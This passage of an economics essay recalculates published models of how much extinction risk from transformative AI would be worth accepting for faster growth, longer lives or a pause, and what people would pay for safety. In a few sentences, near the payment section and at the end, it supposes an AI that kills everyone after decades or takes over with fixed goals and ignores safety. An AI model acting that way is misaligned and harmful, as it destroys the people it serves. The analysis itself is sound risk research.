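This gain doesn't depend on the value of life, v. The future that people would lose through extinction is worth (v + 2) ÷ 0.03 − 11.1 years of consumption. When v is 430, that is about 14,400 years, and the gain of 40.5 years is 0.28 percent of it. When v is 6, the lost future is worth 256 years, and the gain is 16 percent of it.

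### The thresholds with a life-year worth six years of consumption

The table below repeats the calculation with v at 6 for every γ. It keeps Growiec and Prettner's discount rate of 3 percent and their growth rate without AI of 1.75 percent. All its figures are recalculations, not published results.

| Growth with AI | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 percent | 8.1 percent | 4.2 percent | 2.6 percent |
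| 5 percent | 14 percent | 6.6 percent | 3.9 percent |
| 10 percent | 29 percent | 11 percent | 5.9 percent |
| 20 percent | 48 percent | 14 percent | 7.3 percent |
| 30 percent | 59 percent | 16 percent | 7.8 percent |
| 40 percent | 66 percent | 17 percent | 8.1 percent |
| Infinite at once | 100 percent | 19 percent | 9.0 percent |

The baseline threshold rises from 0.28 to 16 percent, close to the 14 percent that Jones's own settings give. When γ is 2, the threshold for 30 percent growth rises almost 7,000-fold.

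Growiec and Prettner conclude that their results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion, which γ measures. But in their tables a higher γ also raises the value of life, from 11 years of consumption to 47,000, and this causes most of the sensitivity. At 30 percent growth, raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the published threshold by a factor of about 39,000. With v fixed at 6, it cuts the threshold by a factor of less than eight. So γ still matters a great deal, but bounded utility alone does not produce the near-zero thresholds.

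With γ at 1.5, slowing growth from 30 to 10 percent lowers the threshold by about a third, and slowing it from 30 to 5 percent lowers it by about three fifths, both before and after the correction. A planner who puts the risk at 10 percent rejects TAI at every growth rate under the published thresholds at this γ, but with v at 6 the decision depends on how fast the economy would grow.

The same formula can be turned round to find the growth rate that would justify a given one-off risk.

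| Risk of immediate extinction | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.9 percent growth | 2.1 percent growth | 2.3 percent growth |
| 5 percent | 2.8 percent growth | 3.9 percent growth | 7.1 percent growth |
| 10 percent | 3.9 percent growth | 8.4 percent growth | none high enough |
| 25 percent | 8.3 percent growth | none high enough | none high enough |

A 1 percent risk of extinction would be acceptable even if AI raised growth only slightly above its usual rate. This depends on the model's assumption that the faster growth lasts forever, since even a small difference in growth eventually makes people much richer.

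AI company leaders have mentioned risks of 10 to 25 percent. For γ = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's published thresholds rule out such risks at any growth rate. For γ = 1, they allow a 10 percent risk at 10 percent growth and a 25 percent risk at 20 percent growth. Setting v to 6 with γ at 1.5 makes a 10 percent risk acceptable if growth exceeds 8.4 percent, but a 25 percent risk is still unacceptable at any growth rate. With these values, Amodei's 10 to 15 percent growth would justify a risk of 11 to 13 percent. At the 3.5 percent growth that economists expect, the acceptable risk would be less than half the lowest figure the company leaders have mentioned.

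Fixing v at 6 brings back a drawback of Jones's model, in which life on less than $2,500 a year counts as worse than death when γ is 1.5. Growiec and Prettner's scale avoids this problem because its threshold is 85 cents a year, and everyone alive lives on far more than that.

A compromise would be to set bare subsistence at $400 a year, a hundredth of American consumption. With γ at 1.5, a year of an American's life is then worth 18 years of consumption, or $720,000. The threshold is 6.2 percent for 30 percent growth, 4.1 percent for 10 percent and 2.4 percent for 5 percent. These thresholds are well below those with v at 6, but still more than 20 times the published ones.

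### Could extinction be that much worse than death?

The value of 6 comes only from small risks to individuals. Growiec and Prettner could defend a very high value of life by arguing, as they do in *The Paradox of Doom*, that extinction would intuitively be a greater loss than all lives combined because it would also destroy humanity's history, heritage and future.

Growiec and Prettner model this intuition with two yearly risks, a chance m that a person dies and a chance M that humanity dies out. A selfish person treats the two alike, since either one ends their life, and values next year's well-being at (1 − M)(1 − m) times this year's. For someone who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves, births make up for deaths if the population is stable, so only extinction reduces the value of the future and the factor becomes 1 − M. If people care less about their children than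 about themselves, births make up for only part of the loss.

This supports treating extinction differently from ordinary death, but it gives little reason to raise the value of life used in the thresholds from 6 to 430. Both Jones's model and Growiec and Prettner's already count the well-being of people who live after everyone alive today has died. The extra loss would have to come from something else, such as the end of human culture. *The Paradox of Doom* also raises doubts about that loss, since the past may matter only because of what it makes possible for people alive today, and people's present well-being may already reflect what they expect of the future.

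The extra loss would also have to be very large when γ is 1.5 or 2. Starting from v = 6 and γ = 1.5, the threshold for 30 percent growth falls from 16 percent to 0.28 percent only if extinction is about 67 times as bad as losing all the welfare that people would have had without AI. Reaching the published threshold requires extinction to be about 7,400 times as bad for γ = 2, but only 1.7 times as bad for γ = 1.

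No single judgement about extinction could explain all three numbers. Someone might believe that the end of humanity is 67 times as bad as the lost welfare, but they would hardly raise that figure to 7,400 because they had changed their mind about how quickly money loses its value. The scale of consumption therefore explains the low published thresholds better than a special aversion to extinction does. A planner who has such an aversion can add it as a separate number and see how much of the result depends on it.

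### What people would pay to make AI safe

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much of their consumption people would give up, every year forever, to remove the risk while keeping the growth. They assume here that nobody can stop TAI from arriving, so the choice is between a dangerous version and a safe one that leaves people with less to consume. They report results only for γ = 1, because with a higher γ the planner either refuses TAI altogether or gives up almost all consumption.

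With logarithmic utility, the share of consumption that people would keep is

share kept = e^(−p × (ln C₀ + g/ρ))

where p is the risk removed. (The general formula in the paper is printed with welfare without TAI where the published results require welfare with safe TAI. Taken literally, it would have people demanding payment to accept safety.) The second column of the table gives the published results for removing a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The third, a new calculation, shows how long it would take for consumption after the payment to return to today's level.

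| Growth with AI | Share of consumption given up | Time to regain today's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 71 percent | 25 years |
| 10 percent | 76 percent | 14 years |
| 20 percent | 82 percent | 9 years |
| 30 percent | 87.5 percent | 7 years |
| 40 percent | 91 percent | 6 years |

Someone who consumes $40,000 today would start with $5,000 a year if growth were 30 percent, or about $11,500 if it were 5 percent.

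Faster growth makes people accept a larger risk and also pay more to avoid one. These results are consistent because each compares TAI with a different alternative. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 3 percent, total welfare is 378 without TAI. With safe TAI, it is 414 if growth is 5 percent and 692 if growth is 30 percent.

The planner decides how much risk to accept by comparing risky TAI with no TAI. Faster growth raises the possible gain from 36 to 314, so the planner will accept more risk to get it. The planner decides how much to pay for safety by comparing risky TAI with safe TAI. A 10 percent chance of extinction reduces expected welfare by a tenth, a loss of 41 at the slower growth rate and 69 at the faster one. Both the gain and the loss are larger with faster growth because people who expect to be very rich have more to gain from reaching that future and more to lose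 if they die first.

The sacrifice is also easier to bear when growth is fast. Giving up a constant share of consumption forever is equivalent to delaying the whole path of growth. What people give up for safety is equivalent to a delay of 25 years at 5 percent growth but only seven years at 30 percent, even though the share they give up is larger when growth is faster.

At 5 percent growth, the planner would not deploy an AI with a 10 percent extinction risk, because that exceeds the 8.7 percent threshold. If people could refuse TAI, they would pay at most 66 percent of their consumption for a safe version, because above that price they would be better off without it. At 30 percent growth, the option to refuse makes no difference, and they would still pay 87.5 percent.

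People would give up similarly large shares of their consumption to avoid other dangers. To avoid certain extinction 100 years after the takeover, they would give up 58 percent at 5 percent growth and 92 percent at 30 percent growth. Growiec and Prettner calculate that giving up 92 percent would have cost the United States $17.3 trillion in 2023, or 64 percent of its GDP. They also consider a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction combined with a 1 percent chance that an AI with good initial goals kills everyone after 50 years. Removing both risks would be worth 15 percent of consumption at 5 percent growth and 25 percent at 30 percent growth.

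The share of consumption people would give up to remove the risk depends much less on the value of life than the thresholds do. With γ at 1 and v at 6, they would still give up 54 percent to remove a 10 percent risk at 5 percent growth, and 80 percent at 30 percent growth. With γ at 1.5 and v at 6, they would give up 62 and 91 percent. So the case for spending heavily on safety is more robust than the claim that no more than a 0.28 percent risk is acceptable.

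Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar order of magnitude without assuming any growth from AI. He values removing a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person and equals $5,000 a year when spread evenly over 20 years. For the same risk, Growiec and Prettner's formula with γ = 1 gives 12 percent of consumption at 5 percent growth and 19 percent at 30 percent growth, or about $4,700 and $7,500 in the first year. Their payments then grow with consumption and never end. Jones compares his figure with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP in reduced economic activity to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

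Actual spending is tiny by comparison. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates of about $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and about 400 people working on alignment, the problem of giving AI goals compatible with human welfare, in 2022. They call the underinvestment "colossal". They calculate what complete safety would be worth, but not how much an extra billion dollars would reduce the risk. If research could remove only a tenth of a 10 percent risk, people with logarithmic utility would pay at most 12 to 19 percent of their consumption for it, which is still thousands of times actual spending.

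## Other assumptions that change how much growth matters

Fast growth probably won't start the day people deploy the AI and last forever, although both extinction-risk models assume it will. Jones's second model, which treats deployment as a single gamble, can also handle growth that ends early, starts late or may not happen. The thresholds for these cases are recalculated using his settings.

### Fast growth that ends

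If 30 percent growth lasts ten years and then falls back to 2 percent, the threshold for γ = 2 works out as follows:

1. As in the earlier example with 10 percent growth, life at the ceiling is worth 350, and the shortfall of 25 without AI leaves 325.
2. During the ten fast years, the shortfall adds up to (1 − e^(−3.2)) ÷ 0.32 = 3.0, where 0.32 is the discount rate of 0.02 plus growth of 0.30.
3. People then consume 20 times as much as today, so the remaining shortfall is a twentieth of 25, or 1.24. Discounting it over ten years reduces it to 1.0.
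4. Total welfare is 350 − 4.0 = 346.0, and the threshold is 1 − 325/346.0 = 6.1 percent.

Permanent 30 percent growth gives 6.3 percent, so everything after the tenth year adds only 0.2 percentage points.

| 30 percent growth lasts | γ = 1.01 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.8 percent | 2.5 percent | 1.8 percent |
| 5 years | 16 percent | 8.6 percent | 5.1 percent |
| 10 years | 26 percent | 12 percent | 6.1 percent |
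| 20 years | 39 percent | 14 percent | 6.3 percent |
| Forever | 63 percent | 14 percent | 6.3 percent |

With γ at 2, 3 percent growth forever justifies a 1.5 percent extinction risk, and a single year of 30 percent growth justifies slightly more. With nearly logarithmic utility, most of the value comes from growth after the first decade, so someone who expects physical limits to end the boom within 10 to 20 years should accept a risk of at most 26 to 39 percent, rather than 63 percent.

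The growth rate also matters more if the boom is short. Ten years of growth raise consumption 2.7-fold at 10 percent a year and 20-fold at 30 percent, and the γ = 2 thresholds are 3.5 and 6.1 percent. If growth lasts forever, the thresholds are closer, at 4.9 and 6.3 percent, because slower growth has time to catch up.

### Fast growth that starts late

People might take the risk long before they see the benefits. If growth stays at 2 percent for 20 years after deployment and then rises permanently to 30 percent, the threshold falls from 6.3 to 2.9 percent for γ = 2, but only from 63 to 54 percent for γ = 1.01. When the boom starts therefore matters more than how long it lasts if utility is bounded, but less if utility is nearly logarithmic.

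Heavy reinvestment has a smaller effect. If people at first consume only 40 of every 100 units of output instead of 75, and their consumption then grows by 30 percent a year, the threshold for γ = 2 is 5.6 percent.

If people could postpone the gamble itself for 20 years, the threshold would then be 4.2 percent. Even without AI, they would be about 50 percent richer by then, so they would have less to gain from further growth and more to lose.

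### Uncertain growth

Nobody knows in advance how fast the economy would grow, so the model averages total welfare over the possible growth rates. In the next table, growth is 30 percent if the AI is as transformative as hoped and 3 percent if it is not.

| Chance of 30 percent growth | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 2.0 percent |
| One in three | 38 percent | 3.2 percent |
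| 50 percent | 47 percent | 4.0 percent |
| 100 percent | 63 percent | 6.3 percent |

Averaging the possible growth rates instead of the welfare they produce gives the wrong answer. A 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth and a 90 percent chance of 3 percent growth average 5.7 percent. When γ is 2, certain growth of 5.7 percent would justify an extinction risk of 3.6 percent, but the gamble justifies a risk of only 2.0 percent, the same as certain growth of about 3.5 percent.

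These figures assume that the extinction risk is the same whether growth turns out fast or slow. Jones thinks the two are probably connected, since an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. Suppose that only an AI that would bring 30 percent growth could kill everyone, and that there is a 10 percent chance that people have this kind. With γ at 2, people who can't tell which kind they have should deploy it if the powerful kind has less than a 19 percent chance of killing them. If tests showed that they had the powerful kind, they should deploy it only if that chance was at most 6.3 percent. When the chance is between those two thresholds, testing could reverse the decision to deploy even if it did nothing to make the AI safer.

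### What a pause is worth

Tom Houlden's forum post extends Jones's first model by adding 2 percent growth in the years when the AI is off. Houlden also estimates the value of a six-month pause before deployment. The AI brings 30 percent annual growth and a 1 percent annual extinction risk, which safety research during the pause lowers to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. He finds that the pause can raise total welfare by as much as 3.27 percent, but it helps only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the research achieves the larger reduction. In the other cases he considers, the loss from delay outweighs the gain from added safety.

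His result for higher γ looks too pessimistic. With γ at 2, a discount rate of 2 percent and a year of life worth six years of consumption, the best plan without a pause is to run the AI for about 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2.4 percent. The delay from a six-month pause lowers total welfare by only 0.05 percent. If the pause also reduces the annual risk from 1 to 0.9 percent, the gain from lower risk is about five times as large as that loss, so welfare rises by about 0.2 percent overall. The pause would break even if it lowered the annual risk to just under 0.98 percent. With logarithmic utility, the same pause raises welfare by about 4 percent.

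Houlden also looked for the best length of pause if the annual risk fell by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. At 10 percent, a five-year pause would lower the annual risk from 1 to 0.6 percent. He originally found that no pause was worthwhile at higher values of γ. In August 2025 he added a correction because his code had settled on solutions that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. With the new code, he found that pauses are worthwhile in some cases where the original table had none. He did not mention the six-month estimates in the correction, although a similar error might explain why they differ from the recalculation.

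Faster growth from AI weakens the case for waiting to deploy it, but the difference is large only when utility is nearly logarithmic (γ close to 1). In Jones's second model, suppose that deploying now carries a one-off extinction risk of 3 percent. With γ at 2, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to 2.8 percent when AI would bring 30 percent growth, or to just under 2.9 percent when it would bring 10 percent. With γ at 1.01, the risk has to fall to 1.8 percent for 30 percent growth, or 2.3 percent for 10 percent growth.

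### Longer lives

An AI that transformed the economy would probably transform medicine too. Jones considers what would happen if it cut the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The effective discount rate, r, includes the death rate, so it falls from 2 to 1.5 percent. With γ at 2 and 10 percent growth, total welfare with AI becomes

7 ÷ 0.015 − 1 ÷ (0.015 + 0.10) = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.0.

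Without AI it is still 325, so the threshold is 1 − 325/458.0 = 29 percent, compared with 4.9 percent without the longer lives. If people lived no longer than they do now, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent. People are already near the upper limit of well-being that consumption can provide, so consuming more adds little, while living longer adds years at their current well-being.

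The table shows the thresholds when AI halves the death rate. Jones published the values for 10 percent and infinite growth, and the rest are recalculations.

| Growth with AI | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent, as without AI | 28 percent | 26 percent | 25 percent |
| 3 percent | 34 percent | 27 percent | 26 percent |
| 10 percent | 57 percent | 29 percent | 27 percent |
| 30 percent | 77 percent | 30 percent | 27 percent |
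| Infinite at once | 95 percent | 30 percent | 27 percent |

With γ at 2 or 3, growth hardly matters. An AI that doubled lifespans without speeding up growth would justify four times as much risk as one that brought 30 percent growth and left lifespans unchanged. Growth could still matter indirectly, because an AI that raised growth only to 3 percent would be less likely to achieve the medical breakthroughs needed to double lifespans.

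Much smaller medical gains would still change the answer. If AI lowered the death rate by only a tenth, the γ = 2 threshold for 10 percent growth would double to 9.7 percent. If it halved the death rate but took 20 years to do so, the threshold would be 23 percent. Removing other extinction risks would also raise the threshold. If pandemics and wars posed a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction that AI could eliminate, it would be 9.6 percent.

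The argument depends on AI being the only way to get these medical benefits. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate just as soon, the highest extinction risk that 10 percent growth would justify falls to 4.3 percent, slightly lower than in the case with no medical progress.

In Jones's formula, fewer deaths and more births have the same effect, since both make the population grow faster. An AI that raised the birth rate by half a percentage point would justify the same 29 percent risk. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, objects that a large enough increase in population growth would justify almost any risk, and that a society that repeatedly took such gambles would eventually destroy itself. If the population grows by 2 percent a year instead of 1, the highest acceptable extinction risk in harsimony's versions of the model is 52 percent if every additional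 person counts equally, 36 percent if welfare rises with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent if extra people add even less.

This is a good objection to counting population growth as a benefit without limit, but the 29 percent threshold does not depend on counting it that way. Someone who cared only about people alive today, and discounted their future well-being by 1 percent a year, would get the same threshold.

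### Giving the future more weight

Jones then lowers the effective discount rate to 0.55 percent. Without longer lives, the threshold for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when γ is 2, because the future lost to extinction now counts for more. When recalculated for finite growth, the threshold falls from 6.3 to 2.8 percent for 30 percent growth and from 4.9 to 2.4 percent for 10 percent growth. The choice between these two growth rates therefore matters even less to a patient planner with bounded utility. When γ is 1.01, the lower discount rate instead raises the threshold for 30 percent growth from 63 to 77 percent, because utility keeps rising in the distant future.

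If AI also halves the death rate, the threshold for infinite consumption at γ = 2 rises to 91 percent. The effective discount rate with AI falls to 0.05 percent, so a constant level of well-being that lasts forever is worth as much as 2,000 undiscounted years of it, compared with 182 years without AI. Most of the welfare at stake is then in the very distant future.

A threshold of 91 percent is hard to take seriously as advice because it depends on the birth rate never changing. Halving the death rate would then make the population almost 150 times as large after a thousand years as it would otherwise have been. Jones gives an alternative that avoids endless population growth, in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population only once, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50 percent, which is still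 very high.

### Bostrom's case for launching early

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes longer lives the centre of the argument. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will die of something. He estimates that people have 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching at once then increases life expectancy if

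(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Economic growth does not appear in the calculation at all.

The 97 percent limit depends on valuing the thousandth year of life as much as the next one. With a discount rate of 3 percent, which Bostrom uses in some of his other calculations, the limit falls to about 44 percent. Higher consumption could raise it, but not by much if utility is bounded. With Jones's utility function and γ at 2, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now, raising the limit from 44 to 52 percent.

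Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He therefore also tries a utility function in which each extra year is worth less than the last, which makes waiting more attractive. The larger limitation is that he counts only people already alive. Anyone who cares about future generations would accept less extinction risk, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while waiting a few decades for safer AI would not.

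His main conclusion is that, if research makes AI safer over time, people should decide when to launch it by comparing the risk that waiting removes with the number of people who die in the meantime. In most of his examples the best delay is shorter than ten years. Very fast safety progress favours a short delay because the risk soon becomes low, and very slow progress also favours an early launch because waiting reduces the risk very little. Longer delays make sense when the initial risk is high and progress is moderate or slow.

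Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore often favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. This plan requires companies to pause just when deployment would be most profitable, and he warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

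### Danger that rises with consumption

So far the extinction risk has not depended on how rich people become. Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that ignores the side effects of growth, such as pollution or more powerful weapons. In one version, the chance of extinction each year is

h = ε × ln C,

where C is consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence and ε measures how strongly the danger rises with it. Extinction is then certain in the end. If people start at subsistence and their consumption grows at rate g, humanity's expected survival is √(π ÷ (2εg)) years.

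With ε at 0.001 and 30 percent growth, expected survival is √(3.1416 ÷ 0.0006), or 72 years. Slowing growth to 10 percent multiplies this by √3, to 125 years. Both figures assume that people start at subsistence. In Growiec and Prettner's calculations they start at about 47,000 times that level, by the previous section's estimate, so the yearly risk exceeds 1 percent from the first day and slower growth helps less. The table uses their formula for both starting points.

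| Growth with AI | Expected survival from subsistence | Expected survival from 47,000 times subsistence | Chance of extinction before consumption rises another 100-fold from the higher start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 72 years | 47 years | 18 percent |
| 10 percent | 125 years | 63 years | 45 percent |
| 5 percent | 177 years | 72 years | 70 percent |

The last column, a new calculation, supports the opposite conclusion. Slower growth lets humanity survive longer on average, but people face many more years of danger before they reach any given level of wealth. A planner who mainly wants people to become rich may therefore prefer fast growth.

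Growiec and Prettner's results reflect this. With nearly logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner accepts an ε of up to 0.00087 for 30 percent growth but only 0.00042 for 10 percent. For 5 percent growth, they list a value close to zero in the published table and write in the text that no solution exists. This looks like a numerical failure, because TAI is better than no TAI when ε is zero, so a small enough positive ε must also be acceptable. Their formula gives about 0.0002.

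In the other version of the model, the yearly risk rises with consumption towards a fixed maximum. With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a maximum of up to 1.7 percent a year for 30 percent growth, 0.7 percent for 10 percent and 0.3 percent for 5 percent. With γ at 1.5, the limit for 30 percent growth is only 0.009 percent. Consumption is so high at the start that the risk begins at about 90 percent of its maximum, so the model is close to one with a constant yearly risk that people can never switch off.

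The very low limit for γ = 1.5 again comes mostly from the implausible value of a life-year. If a life-year is worth six years of consumption, the planner accepts a constant extinction risk of about 0.5 percent a year for 30 percent growth, 0.35 percent for 10 percent growth and 0.2 percent for 5 percent growth.

### How faster growth could make people safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argue that faster growth can lower the total risk of extinction, because richer people value survival more and so spend a larger share of their income on safety. In Bostrom's summary of Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing it. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve the chance of long-run survival, even if it made the next few years more dangerous.

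In a simplified example, suppose humanity faces an extinction risk of 0.5 percent a year until it is ten times as rich, and can then afford to remove the danger completely. At 2 percent growth, this takes 115 years, and the total risk is 44 percent. The total risk falls to 11 percent at 10 percent growth and 4 percent at 30 percent growth. But faster growth doesn't reduce the total risk if the yearly risk rises in proportion to growth.

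In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model, as Growiec and Prettner restate it, the yearly risk is proportional to C^ε × x^β, where C is consumption and x is the share of output that people consume. The rest of output goes to safety, and β measures how strongly that spending reduces risk. Suppose ε is 1, β is 3, output grows by 30 percent a year and x falls by 10 percent a year. Consumption still grows by 20 percent a year, while the yearly risk changes by 20 − 3 × 10 = −10 percent. If the risk starts at 1 percent and keeps falling at this rate, the total risk over all time is just under 10 percent. If output grew by only 5 percent a year, the same fall in x would make consumption shrink by 5 percent a year, and people would be much less willing to pay for the extra safety.

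In this model, humanity avoids eventual extinction only if x falls towards zero fast enough, so safety must in the end take up almost all output. Growiec and Prettner expect something similar if people stay in charge, or if an AI in charge can correct its goals when it discovers a new danger. Their pessimistic results apply to an AI that has taken over with fixed goals and spends nothing on safety. The argument for faster growth is also weak if the main danger comes from the first superintelligent system, because people would face that danger before growth had made them rich enough to pay for protection.
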